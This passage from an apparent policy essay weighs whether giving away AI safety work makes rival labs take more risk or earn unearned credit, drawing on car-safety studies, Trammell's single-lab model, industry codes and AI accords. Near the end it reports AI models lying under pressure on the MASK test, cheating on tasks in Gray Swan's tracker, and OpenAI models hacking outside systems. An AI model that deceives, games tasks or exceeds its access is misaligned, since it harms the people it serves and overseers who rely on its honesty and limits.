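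How rivals respond to free safety work depends on how it changes the value of waiting. In Gan's model, labs speed up when safety research improves from its baseline level, because delay then removes less danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms become more willing to pace themselves, because they give up less growth by staying safe. Every advance carries some risk in Gan's model, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can advance without any danger as long as they stay below a threshold known to everyone.

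AI developers can't reliably tell where serious danger begins. Safety research that lowers the danger by an uncertain amount therefore resembles the improvement in Gan's model, and labs may use part of the safety gain to go faster. An evaluation that reliably identified the danger threshold would bring them closer to the conditions in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm can see whether the other has gone too far.

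## When rivals use added safety to take more risk

Some labs in the race models sped up when safety research became more productive, but a lab could do the same even without rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) distinguishes this response, called risk compensation, from moral hazard. In risk compensation, people take more risk because an action has become less likely to cause harm, while in moral hazard they do so because the harm falls on somebody else, even though the action is as dangerous as before. A free tool that catches half of a model's dangerous faults encourages risk compensation. A donor lab's promise to repair any damage done by a rival's model would create moral hazard, though the donor could withdraw that promise, which it couldn't do with a published tool.

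### Evidence from the road

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that these requirements had not reduced total traffic deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, which Peltzman attributed to drivers taking more risks. This offset roughly all of the safety gain, an offset rate of about 1. In a longer study from December 1975, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman was more cautious and called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

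Other researchers soon disputed the finding. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that Peltzman had worked from trends in published death counts, and that several other studies credited the new features with substantial reductions in deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used detailed records of 236,000 vehicles and linked the federal standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Cars built to the standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*,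 re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign that drivers compensated for the added safety.

Seat belt laws allow a better test, because US states adopted them at different times. A belt does nothing for a pedestrian, so if belted drivers become careless, more pedestrians should die after a state passes a law. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It found that greater belt use reduced deaths among car occupants and had no significant effect on deaths among anyone else. It also explains why some earlier studies had found that drivers compensated for belts by taking more risk. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't make anyone careless.

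Belts still saved fewer lives than expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government had forecast 5,536. If careless driving explained the whole gap, the offset rate would be between 0.46 and 0.73. But careless driving should also have killed more pedestrians, and there was no clear sign of that, so the forecast may have been too high.

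Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent, and most estimates again show no effect on people outside the car. But when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, three of four estimates linked a switch from weaker to stronger enforcement with more deaths among people outside the car.

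The main contrary evidence on ordinary drivers concerns airbags and antilock brakes. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 who switched to one with antilock brakes. Engineers had expected early airbags to cut the chance of injury by 20 percent and the chance of death by up to 40 percent. The study found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had responded to the added safety by driving faster. However, it had no data on how fast anyone drove. Its original sample also contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so it could easily have missed a real reduction in injuries.

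Two of the three researchers, Maheshri and Winston (2026), have since criticised most of the field's methods in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They argue that police crash records can't show how a safety device changes behaviour, because the records leave out accidents that didn't happen. Driving simulators remove the danger that drivers would react to. Statewide totals have neither fault but can be used to answer only a few questions. By this standard, the seat belt studies are more informative about compensation than the much larger set of crash records from the 1970s.

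### Evidence from the racetrack

Compensation is easier to find in motor racing. Sobel and Nesbit studied the American stock car series NASCAR in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). They used 21 years of accident reports, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that they found making cars 10 percent safer led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, too little to increase injuries overall. If injuries are proportional to reckless driving, they would fall by 8.2 percent instead of 10, an offset rate of 0.18.

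Road-safety researchers have an equivalent measure, f, which represents the change in people's behaviour. Science Serving Society, a traffic-safety site, multiplies the improvement engineers expect by 1 + f to get the actual improvement. The offset rate is f with the sign reversed, so f is about −0.18 in the NASCAR example. In Formula One, f may have been close to −1, since *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

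The extra risk can fall on people whom the safety measure doesn't protect. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews in greater danger. Similarly, a donated filter could protect a rival AI lab from embarrassing headlines, much as a belt protects a driver. If the rival then released a more dangerous model, most of the added risk would fall on the public.

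*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* describes one study in which wearing a helmet had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with one. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* reviews a study in which adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed the estimated protection from helmets.

People may also take a long time to adjust. Building Speed reports that when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, car insurance claims dropped by 40 percent for six weeks and then returned to normal. Deaths took two years to return to their earlier level. Drivers had been more careful while the roads felt dangerous. People could be similarly slow to take more risk after a safety improvement, so a study that ends too soon might miss the compensation.

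### A lab with no competitors

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* models a single lab and shows how risk compensation can more than cancel the benefit of safety work, even when the lab is fully rational. People outside the lab first do an amount S of safety work. The lab then chooses C, the capability of the AI it deploys. The lab does no safety work of its own, so the outside work has none to crowd out.

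The AI either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The probability that everyone survives is

P = exp(−C/S).

The lab values the catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the value it places on life without AI. Trammell measures capability by its benefit to the lab, so a doubling of C means twice the benefit, not twice the computing power. The lab therefore chooses C to maximise

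exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

A small increase in C raises the value of survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) for each unit and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The lab does best when these are equal, which gives

C = S − k.

If S is less than k, even a little capability costs more in risk than it is worth, and the lab deploys nothing.

Suppose k is 1. With 2 units of safety work, the lab chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is exp(−1/2), or 61 percent. If safety work doubles to 4 units, the lab raises its capability to 3, and the chance of survival falls to exp(−3/4), or 47 percent. If the lab had kept its capability at 1, the chance would have risen by 17 percentage points, to 78 percent. The increase in capability turns that gain into a loss of 13 points, an offset rate of about 1.8.

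Doubling the safety work halves the proportional loss from each unit of capability, so the lab adds capability until C + k has doubled. Since k is constant, C more than doubles while S only doubles, so the risk, which depends on C divided by S, rises. Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots, which lowers their price and leads people to buy more.

The lab is acting in its own interest. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 because the larger benefit more than makes up for the lower chance of surviving to enjoy it. Someone who valued life without AI as much as the lab does, but got only a tenth as much benefit from capability, would be worse off, with their expected payoff falling from 0.67 to 0.61.

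The result depends on k. If k is 0, the lab regards life without AI as no better than the catastrophe, and it raises capability in exact proportion to safety work. The chance of survival is then 37 percent however much safety work anyone does, so the offset rate is 1. If k is negative, the lab offsets only part of the added safety work. With k at −1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 raises the chance of survival from 22 to 29 percent. The lab with more to lose responds to safety work by becoming more dangerous, which seems odd, but it was also holding back more to begin with.

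A lab may also misjudge how much safer a gift has made it. Suppose a lab has 2 units of safety work, k is 1, and a gift adds 1 unit. A lab that judges the gift correctly raises capability from 1 to 2, and survival falls from 61 to 51 percent. A lab that thinks the gift adds 2 units raises capability to 3, and survival falls to 37 percent. A lab that doesn't notice the improvement keeps capability at 1, and survival rises to 72 percent. Exaggerating the value of a safety tool can therefore do harm even if the tool works.

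### When capability reaches a limit

The lab in Trammell's model can raise C without limit, but a real lab eventually runs out of useful ways to take more risk. The table shows the chance of survival after the lab has responded, with k still at 1 but capability now capped.

| Safety work | No limit | Capability limited to 3 | Capability limited to 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
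| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% | 88% |
| 16 | 39% | 83% | 94% |

With a limit of 1, the lab reaches the limit at 2 units of safety work, and any further work adds to safety in full. With a limit of 3, survival falls until safety work reaches 4 and then recovers. Trammell thinks this U-shape is typical when k is positive and capability has an upper limit. In aviation, for example, if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, almost nobody would fly, so fewer planes would crash in total. Early safety improvements made widespread flying possible, and later ones made each flight much safer because passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

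Trammell mentions that Guest and colleagues (2023) discussed this issue for AI, and they call it the "dangerous valley" problem. In the middle column, a donor that raises safety work from 1 to 4 units leaves the lab in the valley. Another 4 units would raise survival to 69 percent, still below the 100 percent at the start, when the lab deployed nothing. The lab would not want to return to deploying nothing, because it would lose all the benefits of the AI.

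Trammell therefore expects the lab's extra risk-taking to outweigh the benefit of the safety work when three conditions hold. Life without the AI must be better than the catastrophe, the lab must be far below the capability it would choose if safety were no concern, and the safety work must make higher capability less dangerous. A method that secured only weak systems would give the lab a reason to keep building weak ones.

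A reader of the essay replied that labs may not meet the condition about capability. If they are already developing AI nearly as fast as they can, they have little restraint to abandon, so safety work helps as it normally would. Trammell broadly agreed about the AI systems of the time, which were neither very capable nor very dangerous, but thought more labs could well hold back as the stakes rose. Risk compensation may therefore grow as labs start to take the danger seriously.

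The same reader argued that safety work can help even then, by bringing labs' estimates of the danger closer together. If nine labs stop, a tenth that thinks the risk is small may go ahead alone. An evaluation that convinces it of the danger reduces the risk without making anything safer to build. Trammell's model leaves out this effect, because S changes the danger itself and the lab knows how large the danger is. The effect also differs from the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where faster safety progress can make firms more willing to pace themselves.

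### Competition and the limit of performance

Competition gives labs another reason to take more risk when safety improves. Trammell suggests that risk compensation looks stronger in NASCAR than on ordinary roads partly because going slightly faster may win a race but saves a commuter only a few minutes. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe included this competitive pressure in their safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that turned the model into an interactive tool, asks why a breakthrough in alignment might leave deployed AI just as risky as before, even if every company knew how to use it at little cost.

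In the model, each company chooses from a range of possible systems, in which higher performance comes with a greater chance of disaster. A breakthrough makes every system in that range safer. A company could then keep its current performance at lower risk, or move to a riskier and more capable system to get ahead of its rivals. When every company does the latter, competition can cancel the entire safety gain.

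Companies can't use added safety to take more risk if they are already at the performance boundary, the point beyond which better performance is too expensive. Any further safety gain then reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, because such companies tend to be at the boundary already. Among fairly careful companies, small improvements may encourage recklessness, and only the largest are sure to help.

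We can use Trammell's formula to compare two such labs. Suppose neither can go beyond a capability of 3, and a donor doubles safety work from 2 to 4 units. The careful lab has k = 1 and chooses capability as before. The careless lab ignores the danger and always chooses a capability of 3.

| | Capability before | Capability after | Survival before | Survival after | Offset rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
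| Careful lab | 1 | 3 | 61% | 47% | 1.8 |
| Careless lab | 3 | 3 | 22% | 47% | 0 |

The gift makes the careful lab more dangerous on balance, while the careless lab gets the full safety benefit, and the two end up equally dangerous. If each lab could independently cause a catastrophe, the gift would raise the chance of avoiding one altogether from 14 to 22 percent. That chance would have reached 37 percent if the careful lab had not changed its plans, so the overall offset rate is 0.62. The careless lab's presence does not affect the careful lab's choices, because the risk it adds lowers the careful lab's expected payoff by the same proportion at every level of capability.

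So free safety work may embolden laggards less than careful labs, because a laggard that was never holding back for safety's sake has no caution to give up. But the work makes a laggard safer only if the laggard uses it. A lab that ignores danger has no reason to install a tool that only reduces danger, unless installing it takes almost no money or effort, or customers demand it.

Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out safety improvements that also help researchers develop better-performing systems. If the gift in the example also raised the careless lab's limit from 3 to 4, its chance of survival would rise to 37 percent instead of 47, an offset rate of 0.42. Methods that make an AI system both safer and more useful are therefore harder to judge than methods that only make it safer.

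Modeling Cooperation is less worried than Trammell that free safety work will do net harm. In the tradeoff model, a safety improvement raises total risk only if it works at every level of performance and the winner of the race is determined in one particular way. The group thinks this combination is highly unlikely in practice. Trammell also expects rivals to offset only part of the added safety in most cases. The example with an offset rate of 1.8 shows that net harm is possible even when labs act rationally, but the size of that rate comes from the formulas and isn't a forecast for any actual lab.

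Stafford and colleagues find a similar U-shape in a draft model of two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both. Each state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a safer version, or deploy the most capable version it can build. Early safety improvements may raise the risk by tempting a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have avoided. Past a certain level of safety, every further improvement lowers the risk. That level is lower when the two states are more hostile, because a smaller improvement is enough to get them to deploy the most capable version, after which they have no riskier option to switch to.

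### Safety training and the decision to release

Trammell's example of risk compensation in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's rankings of its answers. RLHF makes models more reliable, so it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. It is also an example of free safety research, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 for anyone to use.

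OpenAI's own releases give mixed support to the claim. The company began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and made versions trained with RLHF the default in 2022, so the lack of such training had not kept GPT-3 off the market. But OpenAI then spent about six months making GPT-4 safer and better aligned before releasing it in March 2023. It may have done this because it would not release a stronger model until it was safe enough, or because it wanted a better product, since the same training makes a model more helpful.

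Most of the argument over RLHF has been about this usefulness. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, defended the research in the 2023 essay *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, arguing that RLHF had sped up AI only a little, since simpler training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they found out. Critics replied that RLHF had helped make ChatGPT a success, and that the rush of investment after its release in late 2022 sped up the whole field.

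This dispute doesn't settle whether RLHF caused risk compensation. A lab that releases a model because RLHF has made it profitable is responding to a better product, and it might have released the model even if RLHF had no effect on safety. If Christiano is right that companies would soon have developed the method themselves, then publishing it did less harm than the critics fear and also less good, since the safety gains would have come anyway.

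The link between safeguards and release is clearer where a lab has written it down. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy required stricter protections before it could release a model that could substantially help someone make biological or similar weapons. That May, the company released Claude Opus 4 with those protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The policy would not have let Anthropic release the model in the same form without them. If a donor lab provided such protections for free, a rival with a similar policy might release a dangerous model sooner, while a rival with no such policy would have released the model anyway.

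## When free safety goods give laggards unearned credit

A rival that gets protections for free can also tell customers that its model is protected. Customers, regulators and job applicants see little of what happens inside an AI company, so they judge it largely by what it shows them, such as test scores, a published safety framework or membership of an industry body. When a lab gives away its safety work, both laggards and careful labs can show these things more easily.

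### Costly signals and free badges

In economics, a *signal* is an action that reveals something outsiders can't observe directly. Michael Spence, who set out the theory in 1973, used education as the example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can learn something about it from a degree if less able people find degrees much harder to earn. If anyone could get a degree with no effort, having one wouldn't help employers judge ability.

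Suppose half of all AI labs are careful, half are laggards, and outsiders don't know which are which. A reputation for care is worth 100 to a lab, and a reputation for carelessness is worth 40. A careful lab already has safety staff, so it can run a serious testing programme for 30. A laggard would have to hire the staff first, which brings its cost to 80. The careful lab runs the programme and is left with 70, which is better than the 40 it would have if outsiders thought it careless. A laggard would be left with only 20, so it doesn't run one. Anyone who sees a testing programme can conclude that the lab is careful.

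Now suppose a donor releases a test suite that any lab can run at a cost of 5. Every lab runs it and announces that it did. Outsiders who see only the announcements can't use them to tell the labs apart, so they value every lab at the average, 70, which leaves each with 65 after the cost of testing. The laggard has gained 25 without becoming any safer. The careful lab is 5 worse off than before, even though its testing now costs much less.

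This affects safety if the laggard was close to investing. Suppose a scandal raises the value of a reputation for care from 100 to 130. Without the free suite, the laggard would now hire staff and run a serious programme for 80, since that would leave it with 50 instead of 40. With the suite, it can look like a careful lab for 5, and spending another 80 on the programme would change nothing that outsiders can see. It therefore puts off the hiring. This is crowding out, even though the laggard's safety budget never falls, because it would have invested more without the suite.

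The free suite gives a laggard cover only while outsiders can't tell how a lab used it. A careful lab could invite an auditor to examine everything, which might cost it 20 and cost a laggard 70. At the original values, standing out from the average is worth 30, so the careful lab pays for the audit and the laggard doesn't, and outsiders then give no credit for using the free suite alone.

A lab tells readers more by publishing test results than by announcing that it ran a test, because results can be bad. For example, the sycophancy score xAI published for Grok 4.1 showed a fault that an announcement alone would have hidden.

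### The chemical industry's code

The closest evidence on unearned credit comes from industry codes of conduct. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. They describe how a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making member firms look alike. Without one, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Membership also works as insurance, because after an accident a member can argue that it was following accepted practice.

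Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. These told companies what to do but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report, but nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

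King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of members in the industry rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. For each plant, they added up the reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by how dangerous each one is, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size and line of business.

Companies that were large, well known or more polluting than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of the typical variation in a firm's yearly improvement. In a separate comparison with the years before the programme, non-members' yearly rate of cutting emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2.

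Members may have relaxed because membership protected them from criticism. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it, which then had to work harder. A badge could therefore lead companies without it to do more safety work. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period.

The programme may not have caused the slower improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. They are more confident that Responsible Care didn't make members improve faster than other firms. Following its codes also involved much more than downloading a free test, yet membership still didn't distinguish the cleaner companies.

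### Utilities that joined late

Outsiders may learn more from when a company joins a voluntary programme than from the fact that it joined. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied Climate Challenge, a programme that ran from 1995 to 2000 in which American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Each utility chose its own commitment, faced no penalty for missing it and could leave at any time. The industry hoped that the programme would make regulation unnecessary.

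Of the 132 utilities in the sample, 62 joined at the official launch in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, and then tested whether these likelihoods predicted its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

Overall, participating utilities cut emissions no more than non-participants. Early joiners cut them significantly more than non-participants, while late joiners showed no significant difference. The paper reports a relative reduction of 14.1 percent for early joiners, but its example, a fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, would be a reduction of about 70 percent, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The study included only 21 late joiners, so it could also have missed a modest improvement among them.

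Before the programme began, late joiners had spent less on air pollution controls than either the early joiners or the utilities that never joined. Utilities that stayed out also risked public criticism. Nine months after the launch, a nonprofit put the utility Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A company could answer such criticism by joining, whether or not it cut its emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that latecomers wanted to be associated with respected early members and faced less scrutiny than those members had. Early members may have tolerated this because full participation made the programme look stronger.

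In AI, a donor lab could similarly lend its reputation to laggards by releasing a framework and inviting others to sign it. The first signers may have changed their practices to meet the framework, but a laggard that signs a year later gets much of the same credit.

### Why careful firms help careless ones

Careful firms can have a selfish reason to help laggards even if the laggards take undeserved credit. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Lenox (2004) writes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs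 of failure often fall on the industry collectively. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

Suppose an accident at a laggard would cost the AI industry 1,000 in lost sales and new restrictions, and that a donor lab with 30 percent of the market would bear 300 of it. A free tool that cuts the chance of the accident from 10 to 5 percent is worth 15 to the donor, so giving it away is profitable if it costs 10 to make. A lab with 5 percent of the market would gain only 2.5, so it would not pay for the tool. This fits King and Lenox's finding that the largest and best-known companies were especially likely to join. They suggest that a company such as DuPont has so much at stake that it may share proprietary technology with poor performers.

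The selfish case for giving away safety work depends on customers blaming the whole industry for one lab's accident. If they instead switched from the laggard to the donor, the donor would gain. Customers can easily compare how well two chatbots write code, or how often each refuses a harmless request. Serious accidents are rare, so customers have much less evidence about which lab is more likely to cause one, and some may lose trust in AI as a whole. The selfish case is therefore strongest for work on rare, serious failures.

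A shared reputation can also tempt firms to improve appearances instead of safety. King and Lenox point out that overfishing harms fishermen directly, whereas pollution harms chemical companies only by damaging their reputation. A trade association can therefore protect its members by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. A donor lab may likewise be reluctant to expose a laggard if the scandal would hurt the donor's own sales.

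### Borrowed tests and shared promises in AI

xAI has used an outside test as a formal condition for releasing its models. The test, MASK, comes from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, and measures how often a model under pressure says things that it otherwise represents as false. In the risk management framework it published in August 2025, xAI set itself the condition that a model's dishonesty rate on MASK must be below one in two. Grok 4, with a rate of 43 percent, met it. The free test gave the condition a scientific basis, but xAI chose the pass mark, and a model that lied in almost half of the test cases could pass. The condition gave xAI little cover from anyone who read it, because the document stated the pass mark openly. Someone who knew only that the company tested its models for honesty would have had a better impression.

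Shared promises can hide larger differences in companies' safety work. In May 2024, 16 AI companies, including xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Anthropic had published the first such framework in 2023, so later companies had a model to copy. xAI released a draft in February 2025, said it would finish within three months, and took until August, but it remained a signatory throughout. In May 2024, Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven months later, a panel of outside experts gave Meta an F for safety.

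In these cases, companies had the badge while their safety practices lagged, as the theory predicts. But nobody has shown that customers or regulators demanded less of xAI or Meta because of the badge, or that either company would have invested more in safety without it. The evidence for those two effects comes from the chemical and electricity industries, and it is indirect.

### The White House accord

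On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the agreement is one page long and followed a run of alarming safety failures. President Trump called it "morally binding".

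The companies hope that the accord will improve their reputations. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the accord is basically meant to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". If officials share Sacks's view, signing could reduce the pressure for stricter rules. Yet outsiders could not have learned from a signature what the New York Times reported on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

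Companies gave up little by signing the accord, which, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes, sets no penalties and does not require them to publish their audit results. The promised audits could still make signing a better signal than Responsible Care was in its first decade, when companies graded themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. A thorough audit would cost a careless lab more than a careful one, because the careless lab would have more to fix. But each company hires its own auditor, and if the findings stay private, outsiders will know only that an audit took place.

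Penalties might not solve the problem if companies choose their own targets. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested pledges, fines and peer evaluation, separately and together. Participants proposed their own emissions targets, and the group approved them by majority vote. These agreements did not reduce emissions. A fine for missing a target does little if the target is easy to meet, and xAI's pass mark for honesty has the same problem.

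The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of what the audits could achieve. If they led every lab to raise its safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The fall would be larger if the labs did not also speed up their capability research. The model doesn't predict whether audits would lead labs to increase their safety work.

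All six companies signed at the launch, like the Climate Challenge utilities that did cut their emissions. They are also highly visible and under political pressure, as those utilities were. The evidence from Climate Challenge gives more reason to doubt companies that sign later.

### Rankings that name companies

Evaluations can also expose laggards if someone runs the same tests on every developer's models and publishes the results by name. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst.

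The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades the companies themselves. Outside experts assign the grades from public documents and companies' survey answers. The table compares the grades from December 2024 and December 2025 with how often models cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

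| Developer | Signed the accord | Index grade, 2024 | Index grade, 2025 | Cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | Yes | D+ | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | Yes | D+ | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | Yes | D− | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Meta | Yes | F | D | – |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No | D | D | – |
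| DeepSeek | No | – | D | – |

The accord's signatories include the companies with the highest grades and two with a D. Grok 4.7 cheated more than 60 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, though both developers signed the accord. Google's two models differ almost as much from each other as models from different companies do, so even the developer's name is a poor guide to how safe a particular model is.

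A ranking is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge each firm. Zico Kolter, a founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model had the lowest cheating rate. That is a reason for other testers to repeat the comparison, though it doesn't show bias. A published test can also give developers unearned credit if they train their models to pass it.

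Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have changed any company's plans. The index has a longer record, and some low-ranked companies did disclose more after a bad grade. Meta published a safety framework in February 2025, two months after its F, but it had already promised in Seoul to publish one by then. xAI received a D in July 2025, published a model card and its finished framework in August, and then received another D in the next edition. Between the July grade and the August publications, journalists had criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without safety documentation, and the framework was already overdue. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI both rose from an F in July to a D in December, but the index's criteria also changed between editions. None of this shows that the index caused a laggard to change its behaviour. Because the index's experts rely heavily on documents, a company may also be able to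 improve its grade by publishing more without making its models safer.

There is better evidence that public comparison changed the chemical industry. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited the King and Lenox study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Industry leaders had already discussed outside verification in 1998, so the study didn't start the reform. King and Lenox could also use emissions data that the government required every large plant to report, while AI companies publish nothing comparable on their safety work.

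Public safety comparisons could also weaken a donor lab's reason to help laggards. If customers can see which lab is dangerous, they have less reason to blame the others for its accidents. The donor then loses less when a rival fails and may even win that rival's customers.

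## What has been measured in charity, industrial research and security

The studies of chemical plants and electric utilities compared companies inside a programme with companies outside it, so they could not show how much work a company dropped because someone else had done it. Economists have estimated this directly in charity, where they can count gifts and grants in dollars. If every dollar does the same amount of good and donors give 70 cents less for each dollar a government provides, the offset rate is 0.7.

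### A tax in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) put 108 students from economics courses into groups of three. Each student had seven tokens per round and could pay any number into a fund that benefited the whole group. If everyone tried to maximise their own earnings, each would pay in three, although the group would earn the most if each paid in six. Some groups played the same game with a compulsory payment of two tokens, which represented a tax spent on the public good. Students who cared only about their own earnings would have cut their voluntary payments by two, leaving the total unchanged.

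The untaxed students contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and the taxed students contributed 3.35, including the compulsory two. The tax raised contributions by 0.57 tokens instead of 2, an offset rate of about 0.72. In the final round with each set of partners, the rate rose to 0.84.

Some of the gain came from students who would have given little or nothing without the tax. About 16 percent of the untaxed choices were for zero or one token, and raising just those to two would have increased the average by 0.25. Taxed students also paid in four or more tokens more often, 39 percent of the time compared with 26 percent for untaxed students. Andreoni suggests that the tax guaranteed some contribution from everyone, so generous students had less reason to fear that others would exploit them. A lab that gives away its safety work does not guarantee to its rivals that the others will contribute.

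Other laboratory tests have come closer to complete crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found that students cut their voluntary payments by almost the full amount of the tax. In *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, where participants changed partners every round, two of the three comparisons were consistent with complete crowding out, but the one most like Andreoni's was not.

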